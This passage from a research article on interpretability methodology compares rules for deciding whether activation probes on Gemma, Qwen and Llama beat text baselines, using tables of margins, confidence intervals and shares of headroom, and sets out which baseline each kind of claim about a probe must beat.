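The following table applies several rules to the same five results. The intervals are the widest that the error counts allow, and they don't account for layer selection or shared templates. The share of headroom is Garg's measure with a ceiling of 100%, so it equals the net fraction of the baseline's errors that the probe removes.

| Probe | Margin (points) | Extra questions right | Widest 95% interval | Share of headroom |
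|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or confabulation, Gemma | 16.3 | 87 | 10.6 to 22.0 | 50% |
| Refusal or confabulation, Qwen | 7.4 | 41 | 3.0 to 11.8 | 41% |
| Refusal or confabulation, Llama | 2.2 | 12 | −0.5 to 4.9 | 34% |
| Before or after the cutoff, Qwen | 3.0 | 24 | 1.2 to 4.8 | 63% |
| Correct, before the cutoff only, Qwen | 3.0 | 9 | −3.6 to 9.6 | 16% |

One rule counts **any positive margin** as evidence. It accepts all five probes, including two whose lead may be due to chance. Kazei states this rule in a diagram, but elsewhere also requires the margin to exceed the noise between test sets.

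Another test is whether a probe beats the baseline by a minimum margin set in advance, with the margin's confidence interval entirely above zero. Subhnil and colleagues required a margin of 0.05 AUROC. If we translate that into 5 points of accuracy, only the refusal probes on Gemma and Qwen pass. The cutoff probe fails even though its lead is statistically clear. Even a perfect probe would fail on that task, because the baseline is already within 4.8 points of perfect accuracy.

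The cutoff probe ranks first by share of headroom, ahead of Gemma's refusal probe. Llama's refusal probe looks almost as good as Qwen's, but its 34% share is based on 12 questions, and the interval in the table corresponds to a share between −8% and 77%. Shares therefore need confidence intervals as much as margins do.

**A Z-score against untrained networks.** Kazei didn't test any untrained networks, but suppose that untrained copies of Qwen averaged 78% on correct answers before the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The trained network's 84.8% would give Z = 4.5, so the probe with the smallest share of headroom in the table would clearly pass. The test takes little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 untrained copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. But Z depends on how much scores vary between sets of random weights, not between sets of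 questions. Even testing a hundred untrained networks on the same 296 questions can't show whether the lead would hold on other questions, or whether the probe beats a text classifier.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) requires its probes to score significantly higher than probes trained on shuffled labels, and at least 5% higher on average. A rule of this kind would probably accept even Qwen's probe for obscure questions, which scores 13.8 points above the majority class but below a classifier that uses eight simple numbers.

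For a claim about surface features, it is reasonable to check first that a paired interval for the probe's lead over the strongest text baseline excludes zero, and then to judge the size of that lead as a share of the headroom above the baseline. Comparisons with untrained networks separately test claims about what training contributed.

### Why no fixed number of points suits every task

Two of Qwen's probes in the table beat the baseline by 3.0 points. That means almost two thirds fewer errors than the baseline for the cutoff label, but only a sixth fewer for correct answers. Under a threshold in points, these two leads count the same. Such a threshold is also easier to reach on a label where the baseline is poor, because there is more room to improve on it.

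A minimum margin is still useful because an untried baseline might beat the ones tested. One way to set it is by how much reasonable baselines differ. For obscure questions, replacing TF-IDF with the eight numbers raised the baseline by 7.8 points, so even a 5-point lead over one text classifier would mean little. For refusal or confabulation, all the text baselines on Qwen are within 2 points of each other and the probe leads the best of them by 7.4 points, so only an unusually good new baseline would close the gap.

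Label errors can also change a margin. Kazei had a second AI system, with access to web search, regrade all of Qwen's answers. It agreed with the original labels 87% of the time. With the new labels, the refusal probe's lead over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's lead rose from 6.0 to 9.8. A 5-point threshold would accept both probes with the old labels but only the correctness probe with the new ones. Kazei reports this check only for TF-IDF, which isn't the strongest baseline for correctness.

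### When the baseline is nearly perfect

When a baseline is nearly perfect, a test set can be too small to show that any probe beats it. McNemar's test needs at least six disagreements between the probe and the baseline to give a p-value below 0.05, even if all of them favour the probe, because 2/2⁵ is 0.06 and 2/2⁶ is 0.03. A baseline that is 98% accurate makes four errors on 200 items, so even a perfect probe couldn't reach that threshold. On 300 items the baseline would make six errors and a perfect probe would just reach it, but a few wrong labels would be enough to change the result.

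More items of the same kind reduce sampling error, but they don't make the test more informative in other ways. If the year in a question almost always reveals whether the question falls after the cutoff, a larger set of such questions will still mostly measure how well each method detects years. A harder test set would leave out the years or include years that point to the wrong answer.

A probe's margin over a text baseline can change a lot with the data, as it did for Llama's refusals. Of Llama's wrong answers and refusals on Kazei's questions, 91.9% are refusals, so a text baseline reaches 93.6% accuracy and the probe adds only 2.2 points. Kazei then tested the same model on two public sets of trivia questions, with equal numbers of refusals and other answers. The best text baselines reached 66.0% and 64.8%, and the probes beat them by 18.4 and 25.4 points. The small margin on the original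 questions was therefore due more to those questions than to Llama's activations.

Restricting the data can have a similar effect. All of Qwen's refusals concern events after the cutoff, so a classifier can use the year to rule out refusals on earlier questions. When Kazei kept only the later questions, the strongest baseline fell by 4.6 points and the probe by 2.4, so the margin grew from 7.4 to 9.6 points.

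### Which baseline each claim must beat

The right comparison depends on the claim, and a probe that passes one row of this table may fail the next.

| Claim | Baseline the probe must beat |
|---|---|
| The activations carry some information about the label | The majority class and probes trained on shuffled labels |
| The probe uses more than surface features | The strongest of several tuned classifiers on words, characters and length, given all the text the network has processed |
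| The probe uses context and not only word meanings | An embedding-layer probe that averages over all tokens |
| The probe uses the order of words or events | The best possible method that ignores order, and a classifier on the last few words or events |
| Training above the word vectors made the label easier to read | Several untrained networks that keep the trained word vectors, and the embedding-layer probe |
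| The probe predicts correctness and not just difficulty | A nonlinear model of length and difficulty, or comparisons between answers to the same question |
| The activations add something to a known predictor | That predictor alone, compared with a joint probe that has both inputs |
| The activations reveal more than the model's output does | The model's output probabilities and its first generated word |
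| The probe detects the concept and not the dataset | The same text classifiers, on data from new sources or with misleading cues |
| The probe is worth using as a monitor | The best cheap alternative, given the same number of labels |
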